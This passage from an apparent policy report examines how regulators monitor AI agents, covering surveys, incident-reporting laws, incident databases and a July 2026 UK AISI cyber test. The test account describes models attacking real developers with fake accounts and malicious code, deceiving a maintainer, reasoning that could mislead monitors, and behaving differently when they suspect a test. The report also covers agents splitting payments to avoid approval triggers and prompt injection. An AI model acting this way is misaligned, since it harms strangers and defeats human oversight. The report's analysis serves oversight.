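| Model risk and governance | AI's share of a firm's models; problems that supervisors find; degree of automated decision-making | Supervisors usually look at one firm at a time |
| Fraud and disinformation | Cases involving deepfakes or invented identities; false news that moves prices; customer complaints | Victims may not know that AI was involved |

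The second row matters most for agents, but its indicators are the weakest. The FSB says that direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact, aren't currently available. Only a few authorities collect any data on this, and some of it is firms' opinions about how serious herding might be. Supervisors therefore had only indirect evidence of the risks that don't appear until agents react to each other.

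ChatGPT outages provide one of the better clues to whether investors rely on AI. The FSB cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that found the outages were associated with changes in share trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage is almost an experiment, because it removes the tool from everyone at once for reasons that have little to do with the stock market. It can show that investors rely on a model even if none of them would say so in a survey, but not whether the model makes them all buy the same shares.

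### Counting suppliers

Authorities monitor dependence on a few suppliers better than any other vulnerability, so it is a fair test of how much they can learn about agents from an indicator.

The richest public data come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run since 2019. The latest edition is the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Firms name their main suppliers of cloud computing, models and data, and the indicator is the top three suppliers' share of all those named. In 2024 it was 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The share for models had been 18% two years earlier. In 2026 the top three accounted for 79% of relationships for cloud and computing power.

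Firms report these figures themselves, and such surveys generally don't include AI suppliers. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes one survey as biennial, so it would miss a lot between editions. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its recent pace, it would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

The indicator also counts relationships without measuring how much depends on them, a limit that matters more for agents than for chatbots. A bank that uses a supplier's model to summarise meetings adds one to the count, as does a bank whose agent uses the same model to process a million payments.

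A measure of supplier concentration can also miss a supplier that many firms share indirectly. Suppose ten insurers each buy a claims agent from a different software company, and all ten agents run on the same underlying model. If each insurer names the company it pays, the top three suppliers have 30% of the market, so concentration looks low. But if the model fails, all ten insurers are affected. The FSB calls companies further down the chain "nth-party" suppliers and considers them among the hardest things to assess.

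Another possible measure is how quickly a firm could change supplier. Replacing a chatbot may be fairly easy, but an agent is connected to payment systems and customer records, and its permissions and prompts have been tested with one particular model. For roughly this reason, the FSB expects agents to increase reliance on the companies that build them. It lists the cost and time of switching as a possible indicator but found little evidence that authorities study the subject in depth.

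A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines no longer depends on a supplier to keep it running. But if 50 banks download the same model, they can still make the same mistake on the same day. Measured dependence on suppliers would fall without reducing the danger of a mass sale, so an authority needs to count models as well as suppliers.

The EU has gone beyond surveys by requiring financial firms, under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, to keep registers of their technology contracts and submit them to supervisors, who use them to decide which suppliers are critical. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaving those developers out may have been right at the time. It also fits the problem with the insurers, since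 a bank that uses a model through its cloud provider has its contract with that provider rather than the model's developer.

### Two firms out of 105

The latest British survey is the best count so far of agents in a regulated industry. Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) explains that it was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July. The Bank and the FCA published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

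| Among the 105 firms | Share |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Plan to within 12 months | 14% |
| Use agents to support decisions | 80% |
| Use agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Use agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Use agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

The 80% figure, which made headlines, is the least certain in the table. The share among all respondents would be 43% if none of the 91 other firms had an agent, and 89% if all of them did. The figure also depends on what counts as an agent. One that only supports decisions may be little more than a chatbot with a search function, which the DRCF wouldn't count. The 46% figure covers agents that carry out actions, which is probably closer to what most people mean by the word.

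The 2% represents about two firms. It isn't comparable with the 2024 survey, which found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Those were shares of uses, whereas the new figures are shares of firms, so a bank with one autonomous agent would count the same as a bank with a thousand. Both figures could stay at 2% while the amount of unsupervised work grew enormously.

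The tasks firms give agents are more informative. Productivity and coding agents are the most common. Agents write to customers automatically at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments. For trades, payments and decisions about customers, no more than 9% of firms use agents or expect to within a year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself.

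This is reassuring about trading for now and gives regulators a baseline. If the 9% became 30% in the next survey, herding would be a much more pressing concern. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published a month later, the Financial Policy Committee already warned that agents were making cyber and operational risks more prominent. It based its concern about controlling agents on recent incidents, which a survey of deployments wouldn't pick up.

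Third parties provided 39% of firms' AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms consider highly material, up from 35%. These figures imply that a third-party system was about 1.1 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material in 2024, and about 1.8 times as likely in 2026. Firms seem to have started buying the systems that matter most, although some of the shift may be because different firms answered in each year. Only 24% said they understood these third-party systems in depth, 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances.

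Firms' controls show a similar gap. About 94% of firms have firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported testing for leaks. Since 80% have agents, at least three firms in ten must have agents without ongoing monitoring, unless those firms monitor them in a way the question didn't cover.

The regulators warn against treating the results as a trend. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the mix of firms has changed. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, the 2024 survey covered 118 firms. Adoption has very likely risen, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

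### What a supervisor can check

Surveys record what firms are willing to disclose about themselves, but supervisors can also read the logs, interview the manager responsible and test whether a control works as the firm claims.

The FCA has tested how well older software performs. Banks must screen customers against sanctions lists, and in 2023 the FCA reported that it had used invented test data to assess more than 90 firms and found some of their screening systems badly calibrated. The test is convincing because the FCA knew the right answers in advance. Asking the firms only whether they had a screening system would not have revealed the poor calibration, since presumably all of them would have said yes.

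Direct supervisory work is less common than surveys. Just over a third of the supervisors in the FSB's study have formal reporting on AI, though several others discuss it regularly with firms. British supervisors sometimes get involved before a bank launches an agent. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA as they prepared to try agents with retail customers. Banks will tell a supervisor things in private that they wouldn't share at a roundtable with competitors.

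But outsiders can't check what the supervisor learned. One remedy is to publish the lessons without naming the firms. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) does this with examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, industry contacts and two testing schemes. Examples help other firms avoid mistakes, but they don't show how common those mistakes are.

The US has a comparable publication. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds to oversee its own members, issues an annual report based partly on its examinations. The 2026 edition, from December 2025, added a section on generative AI that covers agents. FINRA's concerns include:

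- agents that act without a human checking and approving what they do
- agents that go beyond what the user intended or authorised
- decisions with so many steps that nobody can reconstruct them
- general-purpose agents that don't know enough about the securities business
- badly designed rewards that lead an agent to act against investors

FINRA suggests that firms consider logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, tracking what agents do, and deciding where a human must be involved. Recording the model version is useful because without it, an examiner can't tell whether a fault came from the firm's instructions or from a supplier's update. FINRA doesn't report how many brokers have had any of these problems.

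One of the FSB's suggested indicators is the trend in problems that supervisors find with AI, ideally divided by type, such as weak validation or poor data. The count depends on how extensively supervisors check. Suppose they examine 20 firms in one year and find 10 problems, then examine 60 firms the next year and find 24. The number of problems has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 per firm. Even the rate would be misleading if they had started with the firms that worried them most.

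Supervisors can also make firms produce the evidence. Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to monitor the results their customers get and be able to demonstrate them. A bank whose agent moves customers' savings therefore has to show that its controls work, and a policy document isn't enough. The firms that reported policies but no ongoing monitoring may find this difficult. The FCA's November 2026 expectations on agents extend beyond financial firms, but the Duty doesn't, so there may be no such evidence for what happens after a bank hands over to someone else's agent.

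### When must an agent ask?

In June 2026 the FSB consulted on "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the subjects of the 12 practices, which include the responsibilities of an institution's board, human oversight and cyber risk. The FSB asked, among other things, whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents.

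Some respondents evidently thought the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft needed more on agents. In the final version, published in October, the FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for closer oversight of riskier uses, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now tells them that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

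A manager who has watched an employee handle 500 invoices correctly can reasonably assume that the employee understands what invoices are for and would query one for a million pounds. The manager has much less reason to assume this about an agent with the same record.

A trigger also produces something to measure. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 and requires approval above that. The bank can count how often the agent asks for approval and how often staff refuse. A supervisor would have to interpret these numbers carefully because, as with the approvals in Claude Code, an absence of refusals could mean that the agent is excellent or that staff have stopped reading the requests. The agent might also split a £9,000 bill into two payments of £4,500, which the rule as written allows. The number of requests would then fall even though the control had stopped working.

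The FSB's guidance is voluntary, so national supervisors decide how much of it to apply. In the British survey, 22% of firms had agents that need approval for certain actions, but that figure doesn't show what triggers the need for approval or how well the approval process works.

### Regulators' own agents

If agents act faster than people can review their actions, supervisors may need software to keep up. The FSB encourages authorities to explore AI tools for monitoring, and the Mills Review calls for the FCA to use them across firms.

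The CMA's agent for detecting drip pricing is an early example. To find a hidden fee, a checker has to pick a ticket as a customer would, go through to the payment page and compare the last price with the first. This takes a person several minutes per site. Every checkout is also laid out differently, so the job is awkward for conventional software but suits an agent. In November 2025 the CMA opened investigations into eight companies over their online pricing after reviewing more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, and an agent could make reviews of that size routine.

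The FCA has used automated tools for longer, mainly against fraud and misleading adverts. It has said it scans about 100,000 new websites a day for signs of a scam. It also had firms change or withdraw 8,582 financial promotions in 2022, compared with 573 the year before, and attributed the increase partly to better technology. Misleading adverts surely didn't become 15 times as common in a year. The number of withdrawn adverts is therefore a poor indicator of consumer harm, because it also rises when detection improves.

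These figures measure activity. To know how well a tool works, you need to know how many of its alerts are wrong and how many cases it misses, and regulators seldom publish either. Even the regulator will find it hard to count the missed cases. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 1% of the 100,000 websites are scams, and that the tool flags 90% of the scams and 2% of the honest sites. It then flags 2,880 sites a day, of which 900 are scams, so staff spend most of their time on false alarms. The other 100 scams are among the roughly 97,000 sites it passed. If staff checked 1,000 of those sites by hand, they would expect to find about one scam.

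The agent will also miss some kinds of cases more often than others. If the CMA's agent runs on the same model as a retailer's sales agent, it may misread a misleading page in the same way and report that the page is fine. A retailer could also deceive the CMA's agent deliberately by recognising it and showing it an honest price. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they ran. A page could even contain a prompt injection telling the agent to find nothing wrong.

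A regulator would benefit somewhat from using a different model from the firms it supervises, though models from different companies also share many of their mistakes. The regulator may also have few suppliers to choose from. If a bank's payment agent and its supervisor's monitoring tool depend on the same cloud provider, one outage could stop both, leaving the supervisor unable to monitor the bank when it most needed to.

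## How do regulators learn from incidents and model tests?

The public learned that an agent had deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 because the founder chose to disclose it. Firms can usually keep such losses private, and a survey of how many firms use agents wouldn't reveal them either. Some governments now require reports of the worst AI failures, but mainly from AI developers and seldom from companies that use AI.

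### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. California counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations.

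| Law | Who reports | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
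| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Same | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where it happened, which tells the Commission | Formally since August 2026, but probably with little effect until December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Yes, since January 2026 |
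| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

The EU dates need some explaining. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* was always due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* leaves that date alone. But nine days before it arrived, the EU published an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A duty on providers of high-risk systems can hardly do much before then. (This is an inference from the text, not an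 official position.)

Providers of general-purpose models have had a duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines: two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still bound by Article 55.

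New York has also changed its law since the governor signed it in December 2025. The amendment, which AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* dates to 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's but kept the much shorter deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The difference between the deadlines may be smaller than it looks, because Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and that can take a while. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

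### An agent wipes the customer records

Suppose the DRCF's imaginary retailer sells in Britain, France, California and New York. Its customer assistant, which runs on another company's frontier model, misreads a request to clean up duplicate accounts and deletes 200,000 customers' records and the backups. Who would have to report the incident, and to whom?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably wouldn't require a report if a shop's customer assistant deleted records, because such an assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it also decided who could buy on credit, it might count as high-risk from December 2027. The Commission's draft guidance takes a broad view of malfunctions, which can include downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton. But the malfunction must also lead to one of the listed harms. A lawyer could argue either way about whether deleted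 records are "serious harm to property", or whether losing them breaches a law that protects the fundamental right to data protection. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

Article 55 raises the same question about harm. It also places the duty on the model's developer, which may never hear about the deletion. The command that caused it looks to the developer like millions of other tool calls.

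The American laws don't cover the case. Nobody died or was injured, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts California's threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. New York's act has a similar definition and wouldn't apply before January. State laws on data breaches mostly concern outsiders obtaining data, so they wouldn't normally cover a deletion.

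An older law does require a report. In Britain and the EU, accidentally destroying personal data is a personal data breach, and the organisation in charge of the data has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The retailer would therefore report to the ICO and its French counterpart, but it wouldn't have to say which model the agent used. If an update to one model caused similar losses at ten retailers, the ICO might receive ten reports that seem unrelated.

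If the records had belonged to a hospital and a patient had died because a doctor couldn't see an allergy, the developer might have to report under both Article 55 and SB 53, even though the agent's mistake would be the same. Reporting under these laws depends on how badly a failure turned out. That is a reasonable way to decide which failures to investigate urgently, but a poor way to find out what agents tend to get wrong.

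### What the public databases count

A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read. People submit news stories and other published accounts, and editors decide which ones describe the same incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find news stories about AI harms and group them into events. The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework, a standard list of facts to record about any AI incident, such as what happened, who was harmed and what the system was for. The European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with the OECD's monitor and framework.

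The AI Incident Database's entry on the UK test of July 2026, described below, shows how much incident counts depend on editors' choices. The entry, number 1633, has a named editor and lists four published accounts, one of them from AISI. The test involved 19 actions by agents based on two companies' models. The database records it as one incident, but another editor could have recorded it as two or ten.

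Incidents involving agents are hard to find in such a collection. One of the classification schemes used with the database records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment, so an agent that deletes records and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice can get the same codes. To count incidents involving agents, a researcher has to read the descriptions or search for the word "agent", which journalists now use very loosely. The OECD's separate scheme for classifying AI systems rates how independently a system acts, but news stories often don't include that information.

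Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and how often somebody publishes a story about a failure, so the increase doesn't mean that AI became 56% more dangerous. For example, if agents do a million jobs in one year, one job in 10,000 causes harm and the press covers 5% of those cases, the database gains five entries. If agents do five million jobs the next year, one in 20,000 causes harm and the press covers 10% of the cases, the database gains 25 entries, even though each job is half as likely to cause harm.

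An incident database can show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, and regulators can learn a lot from reading the cases. They can't use it to work out how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many jobs agents do or what share of their failures reach the press.

### The July 2026 test

Government tests can supply some of the missing information, because the testers know how many times they ran the agent and have a full log of each run. The most instructive example so far is a test that went wrong.

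Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. In each run, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in ten of the runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised action in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

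In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It noticed that a machine on the test network contacted the code-sharing site GitHub, and found a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from, whose developers had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used the anonymity network Tor and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code to the project and e-mailed a developer to urge approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to make it look safe. It called the problems an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them, and tried to put the malicious code back. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

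The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being careful.

A configuration error partly explains the agents' behaviour. In some runs, it put the intended route to the flag off limits, so the agents may have had no legitimate way to succeed. But in other runs, an agent went out of bounds even though it had correct instructions.

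Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this isn't an estimate of how often the model would attack strangers in ordinary use, because the filters were off and the task was sometimes impossible. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub to tell other agents working on the same challenge how to use its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### What the replays showed

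In the log, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. To investigate whether the model had identified its target as a real person, AISI replayed the situation with changes, much as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents.

An agent on a long job regularly replaces its record with a summary, as Yue's e-mail agent did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts indicating, in up to 16 places, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with a simulated internet. In parallel, they asked the model directly what it thought.

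After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So asking an agent whether an action would be wrong doesn't tell you whether it will take that action, though many proposed safeguards rely on such questions. Reading the model's reasoning isn't fully reliable either. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers have such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found favored the conclusion that the target was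 simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning, because the model includes an excuse for the attack.

Other models also attacked in the replays, and Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven tested that never did. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent stuck on a security challenge could attack outsiders, and tested eight models on them.

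| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
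| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for a model's behavior matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it assessed the attack as difficult. The attack might not be difficult for a more capable model with the same inclinations. Astra's 32% is difficult to interpret because its output in 89% of runs stated that its tool results were fabricated, which they were.

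Anthropic's own investigation agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved badly, calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also found that newer models began the attack far less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to this drop, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

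AISI's caution seems right, and models' suspicion that they are being tested is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts in which a model internally treated an audit as a test and let this affect a real choice: 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, government testers will tend to see it behave better than it otherwise would, so bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour.

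The tester also needs access to the model, which developers in Britain give voluntarily. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI included the model in later experiments, but these came too late to warn anyone before the release.

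### Who knew, and when?

AISI discovered the July incident through its general security monitoring, not through the test itself. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. Staff checked the agent's activity, found the malicious code on GitHub and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July. The outside developer who warned about the code probably recognised the attack before AISI did, without knowing it came from a government test.

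AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agents had contacted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded the same day and said it was investigating too. The public learned of the incident a week after its discovery, about half the time that California gives a developer to tell a government office in private. Both analyses explaining the incident came out later, on 23 October.

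Under the definitions, nobody had to report any of this. No one was hurt, and the malicious code never got into the project. California's law covers a model that deceives its own developer in certain ways, but Mythos 5 deceived strangers in a test run by somebody else. The UK has no comparable law. This is the clearest case so far of an agent deceiving real people on its own initiative, and it became public because a government body chose to disclose it despite the embarrassment.

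Other failures stay hidden because nobody has noticed them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found nothing else as serious.

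The company that made the model therefore didn't know about the January break-in for about seven months. A legal deadline of 15 days from discovery wouldn't have helped, because the 15 days would have started only when the company found the break-in. Such deadlines can even reward a company for not looking, since a developer that searches half a billion transcripts will have more incidents to report than one that searches none, and will look worse in the press. A duty to search would address this more directly than a shorter deadline. AISI has been searching too, and by August had scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

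### Near misses, and how pilots report them

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

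Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls to NASA through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish them. It removes the names and publishes the lessons. If the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

No AI law in the table has an equivalent. The EU's definition requires an incident to have led to harm, and California's mostly requires death or injury. If the retailer had restored the 200,000 records from a backup within an hour, it probably wouldn't have had to report the near miss to anyone, even though every other retailer could have learned from it. European data protection law requires organisations to keep an internal record of every breach, including those too small to report, so some of the information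 exists, and regulators could ask for the entries that involve agents.

California keeps incident reports confidential but does little to help others learn from them. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but those versions may omit what companies call trade secrets. Members of the public can submit reports themselves, according to the law firm Sidley. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary, which may be too slow when a model can become obsolete within months. LawAI finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have.

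AI incident reports are also harder to anonymize than aviation reports, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A summary that mentions fake accounts on GitHub in July 2026 would identify the model at once. Whoever publishes the report must either leave out details that make it useful or accept that readers will know which developer it is about.

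The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it and has a strong personal interest in preventing a repeat, but a manager whose agent sent a price list to the wrong supplier may never find out. Airliners of one type also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from 1974 was still useful in 1984, whereas a warning about one model's behavior may not apply to its successor. Publishing a warning about a mountain doesn't make it more dangerous, but if a regulator publishes the exact text that hijacked an agent, attackers will try it on other agents.

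Investigators with a complete log can replay an agent's mistakes, which is a large advantage over investigating air crews. A near-miss system for agents could therefore collect more logs and less testimony, which would also make reports less work to write.

Even in aviation, the voluntary reports don't show how often incidents happen, and NASA warns against using them to estimate that. Accident rates come from compulsory accident reports and counts of flights and hours flown. For agents, the equivalent of hours flown would be the number of jobs or consequential actions, such as payments and deletions. Developers and cloud companies could supply at least part of this count, but none of the four reporting duties requires them to.

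### Telling other governments

The July incident involved a British tester, American models and a website that programmers use worldwide. An agent can cause problems in a country whose regulator does not know of the company running it.

Within the EU, a national authority that receives an Article 73 report must notify the Commission immediately. California may pass its reports to the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if one is created. Neither arrangement sends California's reports to EU regulators. Sharing is also harder because a "serious incident" under EU law may not be a "critical safety incident" in California. A common format like the OECD's would help mainly if governments required companies to use it.

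Incident information is hardest to share between the US and China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent, stuck on a test like AISI's, breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. To the hospital, this would look like espionage or an attack. A quick message about what the agent was doing and how to block it could limit the damage and perhaps prevent retaliation.

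The message would work only if China believed it, and a government would also blame an AI accident after a deliberate attack. The log could make the claim more believable, but it might reveal how a leading model works or what it can break into, which both governments especially want to keep secret. Each would also learn from the other's reports which weaknesses to look for.

A channel also needs someone to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister. Exchanging reports of minor incidents every month, when little is at stake, would show whether anyone answers and give both sides practice at telling an accident from an attack.

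## Has this monitoring found new risks in time?

Scenarios, surveys, incident reports and tests help only if they reveal a risk while there is still time to act. The table gives dates for four risks that are now well known, to check whether monitoring caught them in time. A binding action means a law, order or penalty aimed at the risk itself, since general laws on data, fraud and hacking covered parts of all four from the start. The dates are those of the earliest clear public examples, and earlier ones may exist.

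| Risk | First research demonstration | First known real case | First official warning | First binding action | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | September 2022, a company's Twitter bot | July 2023 | None known | An engineer outside the laboratories |
| AI-run intrusion | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2024, in general terms | August 2025, an EU duty on developers | Officials for the trend, a company for the first case |
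| Collusion between pricing agents | 2018 with older software, 2024 with language models | 2017 with older software (inferred later); none known with language models | March 2017 | 2024, for some shared rent-setting tools; none known for unprompted collusion | Legal scholars, then regulators |
| Personal agents that buy and pay | Mid-2025 | February 2025 | December 2025 | None known | A journalist |

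In September 2022, the engineer Riley Goodside showed that a line of text could make OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore its instructions. Within days, Twitter users made a company's bot post nonsense. Ten months later, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned about instructions hidden in web pages and documents. That was almost two years before EchoLeak exposed the same weakness in Microsoft's office assistant. Developers therefore had plenty of notice, but they had no reliable fix.

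For intrusion, the official forecast came before the first demonstration. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would increase the number and impact of cyberattacks within two years. A month later, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois showed GPT-4 agents breaking into test websites by themselves. In May 2025 the NCSC said that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Four months later, Anthropic caught the espionage group whose agent did most of the tactical work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so strictly speaking the forecast has held, but a company that had relaxed because of it would have been unprepared for an attack this automated.

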